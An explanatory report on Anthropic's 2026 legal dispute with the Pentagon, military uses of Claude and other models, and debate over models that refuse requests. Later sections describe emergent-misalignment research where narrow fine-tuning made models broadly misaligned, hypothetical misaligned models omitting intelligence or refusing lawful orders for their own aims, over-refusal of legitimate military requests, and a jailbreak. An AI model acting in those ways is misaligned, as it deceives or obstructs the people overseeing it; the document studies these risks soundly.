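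On substance, Lin read the older law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and argued for them over months of polite emails. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking hard questions or stubbornly insisting on a clause, even if the department trusts it less as a result.

The department also made substantial procedural errors. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the assessment instead. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they were inadequate, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. One obvious option was to use the ordinary procurement process to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's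 help.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment. Her best evidence is Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The company had held the same two limits for two years, during which the department gave it a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply chain concern. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without going public, but Lin held that it had not proved this.

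She also found that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. Michael's central fear, that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, rested on a technical mistake that the company could easily have corrected at a hearing.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She blocked the punishment that went beyond a change of supplier, but left the department free to choose other suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

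### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court in Washington had taken a different view early on, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the department obtains AI during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasted this four-page order with Lin's 43-page ruling in March. Because the exclusion stayed in force, Lin's order could not restore Claude's place in the department's systems.

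In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion. The majority interpreted "manipulate" to include acts done without any bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic has "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

That conclusion rested mostly on facts about training. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had kept the model from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He also relied on the questioned operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

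This reasoning fits trained refusals better than the two limits that started the dispute, which on Claude Gov were only contract terms. The only refusals of government work that Lin described were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude. The majority also relied on Anthropic's influence over each new version, but that risk comes from future models more than from anything the company had done with the two clauses.

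The majority was also more willing than Lin to accept the department's shortcuts. It approved Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. It held that any error in giving notice was harmless because the department sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind.

That part of the ruling is in tension with a decision the D.C. Circuit itself had made five weeks earlier. In a case about Hesai, which the government had labelled a Chinese military company, the court held that officials must normally disclose their unclassified evidence and hear the company first. Lin relied on that decision. The September majority found that the need to move quickly justified hearing Anthropic afterwards.

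The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had acted because the company refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

The timing supports this view to some extent. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he made it depend on the contract term, not on Anthropic's silence. Michael's email of 4 March also fits, since it suggests that the department still mainly wanted a deal. But it also makes it hard to believe that he thought Anthropic was a likely saboteur. Nor does a contract dispute explain why the penalties reached agencies with no military role. Only Lin reviewed those wider penalties.

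### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had expressed her doubts at the hearing in May. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," she said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In her dissent, she read "manipulate" in light of the words before it. Because the list begins with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, she concluded that "otherwise manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. By the same reasoning, a stadium sign banning "knives, guns and other items" would not ban sandwiches.

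The text also gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "maliciously" beside only one of the acts, which suggests that it chose not to require a bad motive for the others. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". However, the majority's reading would cover every AI company. They all train their models to refuse something, and under that reading this manipulates the product in a way that denies the user some function. The remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security, and the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on that question.

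Henderson predicted that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI's agreement makes this prediction somewhat more plausible, because OpenAI says it keeps control of safety software that could in principle block requests. The department accepted that arrangement, but the majority's definition would let it reverse that decision.

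Critics outside the court have made similar points. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a computer and communications trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of more uncertainty for contractors.

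### Why both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed separate decisions that Hegseth made under separate laws. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review exclusions under section 4713, so Lin could not have struck down the decision made under that section. Appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco, not to the D.C. Circuit.

After losing in August, the government relied on this separation, telling the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported. Katsas later wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252.

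The two rulings conflict on the constitutional questions. Both designations arose from the same events and largely the same memo, but Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. Both rulings can stand legally, but their accounts of the department's motives cannot both be fully right.

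The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. A company that builds fighter jets for the department may still use Claude to design parts for a civilian airliner, because Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She also blocked Trump's order, so civilian agencies may use Claude. The June memorandum NSPM-11 is a separate obstacle for national security agencies.

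### What the courts left undecided

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to direct weapons or to monitor Americans at scale. The D.C. Circuit noted that a model like Claude could in theory identify a target and launch a strike by itself, but did not assess how often the model would choose the wrong target. Amodei's claim about reliability therefore remains Anthropic's own judgment, based on tests that do not appear in either ruling.

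The judges also did not rule on whether the department should have the two uses available. Lin treated Anthropic's limits as a legitimate subject of public debate. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the D.C. Circuit held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. A court could accept both positions without deciding whether the limits are wise.

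### Appeals, contracts and Mythos

In late November, the main open question was whether the full D.C. Circuit would rehear Anthropic's case. The company argues that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse predicts that the court will agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The tension with the Hesai decision may also help Anthropic. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

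Sources disagree on whether Anthropic's existing contracts were cancelled. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, the department cancelled them after the designation. But the government's lawyers argued before Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, which Lin attributed to her March order. The lawyers were in a better position to know, so the $200 million agreement of 2025 may still have formally existed in August, even though the department was removing the product it paid for.

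Meanwhile, the government kept dealing with Anthropic over Mythos, a model the company announced on 7 April for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing it to anyone outside the company and later gave government partners access. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports from around the same time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, which was then removing Anthropic's products as a security risk.

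Lin treated these dealings as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. They are good evidence, though not conclusive. An engineer can check any flaw Mythos reports before acting on it, which takes less trust than relying on Claude during a military operation. But an agency that believed Anthropic might plant hidden faults in its models would be unwise to let one of them examine its software at all.

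Relations worsened again in June, when the administration's export controls led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) explained that the order barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, the administration blamed a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and complained that Amodei had not taken it seriously enough. Officials who had objected in February that Claude's limits were too strict were now objecting that Fable's safeguards were too easy to evade. By late August the government was again talking with Anthropic about how to use Mythos in sensitive work.

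## Recorded military use of these models

The best-documented military use of the four companies' models is inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Under Secretary Emil Michael has said on the record that Maven moved off Claude and that its users now have ChatGPT and Grok. The models' role there is much less certain. The accounts of Claude helping to find targets in Iran, and those linking it to the capture of Venezuela's president, come from newspapers that relied at least partly on unnamed sources.

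The table compares the work named in the 2025 contract papers with publicly known uses. An official statement is one from a named official or the department itself, and a court finding is one from a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuits.

| Work named in the 2025 papers | Most specific known use | Strongest public source |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting and enterprise work in general | Claude at defense and intelligence agencies since 2024 | Court finding |
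| Enterprise work | Everyday office tasks on GenAI.mil | Official statements |
| Better military decision making | Claude, then ChatGPT and Grok, in Maven | Official statement |
| Intelligence analysis | Anthropic's technology on imagery and other intelligence data | Press report |
| Cybersecurity | Mythos at the National Security Agency, with no known link to the 2025 award | Press reports cited by a court |
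| Autonomous systems | None linked to the four companies' models | None |
| Not named in the readable text | Claude in an overseas military operation | Official memo and court opinion; only the press names Venezuela |
| Not named in the readable text | Claude for identifying targets in Iran | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |

The court finding in the first row rests on Anthropic's evidence that the agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this evidence because the government did not dispute it, but did not go into what the agencies used Claude for.

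We also learn little about the $200 million agreements from the uses closest to combat. Claude reached Maven through Palantir, not through Anthropic's own award. The Intercept writes that the tools now on classified networks are based on prototypes from the 2025 agreements. That may be true of ChatGPT and Grok, but the department was already using Claude Gov four months before Anthropic's award.

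### Language models inside Maven

Claude was one component of Maven, which officers use to search intelligence data and plan operations. Maven used "multiple prompts and workflows" built with "Claude code", according to a Reuters report relayed by The Jerusalem Post. A prompt here is the text that the software sends to the model, usually an instruction with some material attached, and a workflow is a series of such steps. By this account, Maven used Claude for particular tasks, not to run the system.

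The wording leaves some doubt even about that, because Claude Code is also the name of Anthropic's programming tool, and Reuters may have meant that engineers used it to write parts of Maven. But the mention of prompts suggests that a language model was also answering requests while officers worked.

The fullest public description of the inputs and outputs is still vague. Paige McNamee, writing for the news site Capital Brief, relayed a Washington Post report that Maven was drawing on a vast amount of classified data to provide "real-time targeting and target prioritisation" in Iran. That describes Maven as a whole and doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of the databases, maps and other software around it.

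Claude probably worked mostly with text. The original Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage years before language models were good enough for this work, so separate image-recognition software may well still do that job. In a hypothetical example, an officer might ask for every report from the past two days that mentions missile launchers near a certain town. Maven would find the reports and send them to the model with the question. The model would return a summary, perhaps with a list of locations that Maven could put on a map.

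Even that modest job can affect who gets bombed. The model might count one launcher twice because two reports spell the town differently, or fail to mention that a report is several years old. If the officer also asked for the locations in order of importance, the model would influence which ones received attention first.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Built In states as fact that Claude was used in the operation. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* says only that Claude "may have" helped to plan the capture, even though Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, supported the government in court. Both accounts rely on earlier press reports.

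Official documents provide good evidence only that Claude supported at least one real operation. In his memo of 2 March, Michael complained about the questioned operation, mentioning "our warfighting systems" and "a time of active military operations". He was complaining about a use that had already begun, but the passage doesn't name the country.

The D.C. Circuit called it an "ongoing overseas military operation". That is an odd description of a capture completed on 3 January, if Anthropic heard about Claude's part only afterwards. The judges may have meant a longer campaign around Venezuela or, less likely, the press may have linked the complaint to the wrong operation.

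None of these accounts describes what Claude did. Planning a capture involves a lot of work suited to a language model, such as translating Spanish messages or summarising reports on the guards' routines. Claude might have been important to the plan or helped with only one minor document.

The America First Policy Institute also relays reports that Anthropic did not know about the use and thought it might have broken the company's terms. The first claim is easy to believe because Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. The second is harder to assess. Although a capture by soldiers is neither mass surveillance of Americans nor lethal autonomous warfare, Anthropic's policy still had other restrictions in January. But neither Michael in his memo nor Amodei in his assurance to the department treated the use as a breach.

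### The war on Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the removal of Anthropic's products. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

In the most direct claim about Claude, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Hegseth's order banning Anthropic had the company continue its services for up to six months, so this use did not break the order, though The Intercept, citing the Journal's report, describes it as happening despite the ban. Two of the Washington Post's sources also expected the military to keep using Claude until a replacement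 was ready.

Claude was probably in Maven when the bombing started, and any frontier language model working there was almost certainly Claude. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) noted that xAI had become only the second company approved for classified settings that week. OpenAI signed its classified agreement the day before the war, so neither company had much time to install anything. Michael later said that the Pentagon had relied on a single model.

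Claude's contribution to the strikes is much less clear. Fox News (2026) reported that the military had acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and had said that humans make the final decisions. "Advanced AI tools" could mean Claude, image-recognition software or both.

The number of targets also can't show that officers failed to check what the software gave them, though it is a reason to ask how carefully they did. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people work on targets at once. If 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 20 targets and 72 minutes for each one. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war.

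### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

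These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If an old record listed the school building as a military site, Maven could have displayed that record as designed, and the strike would still have been a terrible mistake. Palantir could truthfully say that its software had worked, and officials could fairly say that officers had trusted it too much. The report of ignored warnings suggests more clearly that people were at fault, because it implies that somebody had raised the problem in time.

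Claude's role in this strike, if any, is unknown, and none of these accounts establishes that it handled information about the school. Claude was part of Maven, but it may not have processed every target there. It might have summarised an old record without taking its date into account, or helped to rank the building among other targets. Planners might equally have chosen the target before the war without using Claude.

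Anthropic cannot answer the question. Amodei has said that he does not know and that a human makes the final decision (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). He may well be right about the human's role, but he can't know it from watching the system. The department and its contractors are better placed to find out. If they kept the prompts and answers, investigators could check whether Claude received anything about the building and whether an officer relied on the reply.

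### The replacement of Claude

In early June 2026 the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent reported that on 10 September Michael told reporters about 90% of the work had moved off Claude, and that all of the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". Maven therefore probably switched models in late spring or early summer, perhaps while tests continued on other systems.

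The 90% figure is Michael's estimate. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported it the same day, but also from Michael, so it isn't independent confirmation. It is also unclear what he was counting, and 90% of users could represent a very different amount of work from 90% of software programs or of requests to the models.

By then the department had missed its own 180-day deadline, which ran out at the beginning of September. Michael said the department was "on track" to finish by the end of that month, but that forecast does not establish that the last tenth moved on time. Finishing might not have removed every Anthropic model from the department either, since the National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying Mythos in April.

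Michael said the change had "been great". He said military users of Maven who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He added that each model has different strengths depending on the mission. He left Gemini out of this comparison, so it is unclear whether Maven's users had it.

Michael's comparison is weak evidence about which company makes the better military model. He negotiated the failed deal with Anthropic and wrote the memo against it, and he gave no test results. The users were also probably comparing new models with an old one, because the department is unlikely to have installed a newer Claude in Maven after ordering Claude's removal. Grok's speed would help a headquarters only if its answers were accurate enough to act on.

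### Human decisions about targets and weapons

No public evidence shows any of these models selecting and attacking a target, or controlling a weapon, without a human decision. In Iran, the models were reportedly used to identify and prioritise targets, which still leaves an officer to decide whether to strike. The D.C. Circuit's remark about Claude launching a strike by itself described a possible use, not something the department had done.

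The Intercept also cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software running on Nvidia chips. It does not link the drones to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Machine learning includes many kinds of software besides language models, and a drone that has to recognise a vehicle is more likely to carry a small program built for that purpose.

Officials' assurances don't rule out autonomous weapons. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That describes an intention, and "involvement" might mean only switching the weapon on. Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar the use of AI for autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 does not ban such weapons.

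The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since these systems are classified. A human decision can also be a formality. If officers approved almost everything Maven suggested, the software would in practice have been choosing the targets. The published accounts of the Iran campaign do not give the rejection rate or the time officers spent on each suggestion.

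## Arguments for and against military models that seldom refuse

Most of the public argument has been about the limits in Anthropic's contract, but much of it applies equally to refusals. A refusal hinders an officer in a hurry more than a contract term does, because the officer doesn't get an answer, whereas a contract term doesn't stop the software from working.

### Refusals in combat

On a podcast in March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled worrying after the Venezuela raid that the software might fail or refuse a request during the next such operation and leave "our people at risk" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

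The argument assumes that troops need the model's answer, that they cannot get it in time any other way, and that the model might refuse a legitimate request. All three assumptions were plausible in early 2026. In tests, public models refused many realistic military requests, and until shortly before the podcast Claude was the only model authorised for classified work.

Michael's own remedy was to bring in more suppliers. "I need redundancy," he said. If one model refuses a request, an officer may lose only the time it takes to ask another. Redundancy helps less if both models refuse the same requests, which is likely when companies train their models to guard against similar dangers.

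The strength of the argument also depends on the task. A medic treating soldiers for nerve agent poisoning may need to know within a minute what the agent does to the body, and someone could die if the model refuses to answer. An analyst who wants profiles of everyone in a town can usually wait a day. The danger of delay is therefore a good reason to remove refusals from the medic's model, but it gives little reason to remove them for the analyst's request.

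Wrong answers can also lead to deaths, and the one published attempt to remove refusals from a finished military model made it less accurate. A company that trains a model to refuse less therefore has to show that the additional answers are correct.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reply in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said that, to the company's knowledge, nobody on the ground had run into its two limits, which he put at about 1% of uses. Anthropic cannot see what officers ask, so he was relying on the absence of complaints. He also didn't address how often Claude Gov refused for reasons other than the contract limits.

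### A company's values and lawful orders

Michael also objects on principle. He complained that Claude has "a soul, a 'constitution'—not the US Constitution", according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk*. On this view, the law determines what the military may do, and an officer who gives a lawful order is entitled to have it carried out. A company that trains its own preferences into a model changes the result of that order in every unit that uses the model.

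The CBS interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, put the point to Amodei by comparing his company to Boeing, which builds military aircraft but doesn't tell the armed forces what to do with them. Amodei answered that a general has a pretty good understanding of how an aircraft works, while AI is new and changing fast, and that "we are a good judge of what our models can do reliably".

The comparison with an aircraft maker works for reliability. Aircraft makers tell pilots how fast they can fly before the wings fail, and nobody calls this a veto over military operations. The comparison works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic mainly objects to what the government would do with a tool that worked. To defend that limit, Amodei needs his other argument, that a private company may choose what to sell and the customer may go elsewhere.

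A model without the company's values would still have values, because somebody has to choose its training examples, and those choices affect how it handles requests that may or may not be lawful. The department could reasonably insist on making these choices for its own edition. It could also require a written list of what the model will refuse, so that commanders could plan for those refusals. Either demand would address Michael's complaint more directly than asking for as few refusals as possible.

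### Who answers for war

The America First Policy Institute, the think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (O'Neill, 2026) summarises its reasoning that companies do not answer to the public, so "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". After the August ruling, the institute called control by companies a "private veto over lawful operations".

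Officials can be held accountable for their decisions only if someone knows what those decisions were. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the contract terms in March, and in July she wrote to Hegseth to complain of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers". In the March letter, Warren (2026) also accused Hegseth of decimating offices that Congress had set up to prevent civilian deaths, including the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a similar complaint about the "routine sidelining of military attorneys", who would normally advise on what an "any lawful use" term permits.

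Both senators are critics of the administration, but if they are right, the accountability the institute relies on is weak in practice. That alone doesn't mean a company should provide the missing check, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

The two sides agree that Congress should settle the matter. The America First Policy Institute suggested that Anthropic take its worries about surveillance to Congress instead of raising them in a contract dispute. Amodei told CBS that it is "Congress's job" to write the rules, and that an argument between a company and the Pentagon is not the right long-term solution. Until Congress acts, the institute would let the department do whatever existing law allows, while Amodei would have the company hold back.

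The institute's argument is strongest where a company's refusal would stop the government. That was nearly the case when Claude was the only model on the classified networks. Now that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX also supply them, the department mostly uses a different product when one company refuses. If every supplier trained its models to refuse the same lawful task, refusal would again stop the government.

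### Reliability

Anthropic's first argument against unlimited use is practical. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that supplying them for that purpose would endanger both troops and civilians. Amodei told CBS that such a weapon might shoot a civilian or fire on its own side.

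More than 30 employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, agreed in a court brief they signed in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (quoted in Newswav, *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*). Their agreement carries some weight because they know the technology and their employers were competing for Anthropic's work. But none of these statements gives an error rate. In a brief supporting Anthropic, Fourteen Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) contrasted AI weapons with the self-driving car company Waymo, which holds itself to a standard of "demonstrably safe AI".

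The Pentagon can argue that testing weapons is part of its job and that it should judge the results itself. According to Nonzero's *Dario Amodei isn't the hero we need*, an official said that Pentagon rules already keep human judgment in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, which would make Anthropic's clause unnecessary. Directive 3000.09 is less strict than the official's description. Amodei says Anthropic offered to develop prototypes with the department in a "sandbox", a closed test environment, but that the department wasn't interested unless it could do whatever it wanted from the start.

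Objections based on reliability also become outdated as models improve. Amodei told CBS that he is "not categorically against fully autonomous weapons" and that the United States may need them if its adversaries build them. He was describing the models of February 2026, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so anyone making the same argument now needs new tests.

Unreliability also does not show that a model should refuse more often, because a model that cannot tell an ambulance from a troop carrier may be just as bad at recognising which requests it cannot handle. An engineer who knows the error rate can keep the model away from the weapon altogether, which is safer than relying on it to refuse at the right moment.

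Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), made on behalf of human rights groups that supported neither side in court, argued that Anthropic's limit overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems already in use. A person still approves each strike in these systems, but a ban on full autonomy would not stop an officer from approving a bad list of targets. Refusals would rarely prevent this either, because the requests behind such a list look routine.

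### Laws written before the technology

Amodei's argument about surveillance starts from the government's purchases of Americans' personal data. These purchases used to matter less because nobody could read all the records. AI can now combine scattered records into what his February statement calls "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", so the practice can become far more intrusive while remaining just as legal.

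The shortage of labour used to help protect people from mass profiling. If an analyst needs two hours to build one profile, a million profiles take two million hours, or about 1,000 analysts working for a year. A model running on enough computers might finish in days.

Michael replied on social media that mass surveillance that violates the Fourth Amendment "is illegal", so the department "would never do it". Reason (2026) objected that governments sometimes do illegal things. More importantly, Michael did not address Amodei's main worry, which was about surveillance that the courts have not found illegal.

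The signatories of the researchers' brief called developers' limits a "vital safeguard" as long as no public law covers these uses, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. A gap in the law does not by itself give a company the right to fill it, and Congress may have left some practices legal on purpose. But a supplier that declines to help with one of them isn't changing the law, and the department can still do the work by other means.

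Refusals are a poor safeguard against this danger. An agency can ask for a million profiles one at a time, and each request may look like a routine background check. The model normally has no record of the other requests, so training it to refuse would mostly stop an analyst who described the entire plan in one message. A contract term covers the whole programme, and software that counts requests could at least detect the pattern.

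### Refusal as a check on unlawful orders

US troops must obey lawful orders but can be prosecuted for carrying out clearly illegal ones. A leader who wants to use the military for a crime therefore needs many people to cooperate. Amodei told the New York Times, in an interview quoted by Salon (2026), that constitutional protections depend on there being "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders". Fully autonomous weapons might remove those people. He gave CBS the example of 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group, and asked "who can say no". In an essay a month earlier, he had worried about too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

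The same reasoning applies to surveillance. Each of the 1,000 analysts in the calculation above could object, resign or tell a journalist, and replacing them with a model removes all of those chances.

If machines do soldiers' work, a model that refused clearly unlawful orders could restore part of the check that soldiers provide by refusing them. It would be a weaker check. If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A hundred copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same training. If one copy accepts the order, the others probably will too.

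The figure for soldiers is too high, because real soldiers copy each other and fear punishment. One soldier's refusal may not stop the other 99, but it does produce a witness, while a model's refusal may leave only an entry in a log that the department controls. The person giving the order can also reword it until the model complies, or have technicians install a different model.

A model also knows less than a soldier on the spot. It may not be able to tell whether a convoy carries missiles or families, and a false statement in the request could make a massacre look like a lawful strike. A model that refused whenever it lacked such facts would be useless in war. A narrower, practical rule would have the model treat orders as lawful by default, roughly as soldiers do, and refuse only when the text itself shows a serious crime, such as an instruction to kill prisoners.

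Such a model could still refuse very little legitimate work, like edition B in the earlier example, so the argument is compatible with what soldiers need. It does conflict with a contract that rewards the fewest refusals of any kind. It is also unclear who would define a serious crime, though the laws of war already name many, and the department could hardly object to a model that refused to help its staff break those laws.

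The Catholic theologians would still object to a machine that could refuse orders. They argue that a just war requires a human to judge whether force is proportionate and spares noncombatants, and that such judgments are "not mere pattern matching". They also argue that autonomous weapons obscure who is responsible for a death. They would reject even a perfectly reliable autonomous weapon, so they disagree with both Amodei and the Pentagon.

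### Refusals and misaligned models

These arguments all concern misuse, where a person asks for something and the model's answer does harm. Misalignment is a different risk, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that language models can produce answers that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision.

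Refusals offer weak protection against this because they depend on the model identifying a request as harmful. If an officer asked for an intelligence summary and a misaligned model left out one enemy unit, the request itself would have given the model no reason to refuse. Detecting the omission requires other measures, such as checking the summary against its sources or testing the model before use.

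Refusals can help indirectly if a misaligned agent asks a second model to write an attack on a computer network, because the second model might refuse. But a model that declined lawful orders in pursuit of some aim of its own would also be misaligned, and an officer might mistake its refusals for ordinary caution. A model's refusal rate is therefore not evidence of whether it is aligned.

Retraining a model to refuse less might also change its other behavior, and the military may give a model that refuses less more work to do unsupervised.

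### Narrow retraining with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

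Other researchers have since produced the effect without any code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families broadly misaligned. A very small add-on to a model's weights was enough to cause this.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has the clearest figures. It tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B before and after training on risky financial data. The next table also includes results for "steering", in which researchers adjust the model's internal activity while it answers, in this case towards honesty.

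| Llama 3.3 70B | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After training on risky financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered, one method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered, another method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it was before the damage, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. A company that caused this damage by accident would do better to discard the model and retrain than to patch it.

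Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is uneven across questions. None of the training schedules they tried kept the model clearly better aligned while teaching the narrow task equally well. The model's internal activity on a test question before the training could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A company's testers might use this to decide which questions to check first.

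These experiments apply only indirectly to government editions, because the researchers trained models to give answers that were bad for the user, whereas a company loosening a military model would train it to give good answers to a legitimate user. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned. They also found that models trained to accept harmful requests gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions than models trained on code with hidden flaws.

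Both comparisons suggest that training a model to answer a targeting officer is less dangerous than training it to deceive a programmer. They also suggest the easy precaution of stating in each training example who is asking and why the request is legitimate. Without that context, full answers about killing people might teach the model that it is the kind of assistant that helps anyone do harm.

No company has published a test for emergent misalignment in a government edition, so there is no direct evidence of whether any of them has the problem. If a maker changed only the contract or the standing instructions, those changes could not have caused it, because neither alters the model's weights.

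### Wider powers and simulated wars

A model that often refuses is hard to use as an agent, since one refusal can halt a 50-step task. Fewer refusals make it practical to give the model longer tasks and more tools, but its errors then do more harm. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake and nobody checks the work in between, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is about 39%. A model with an unintended aim would also do more damage if it could send orders than if it could only draft them.

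War games give some idea of what models do when given control of nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini played opposing leaders. The models chose actions from a scale on which 450 was the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 was strategic nuclear war.

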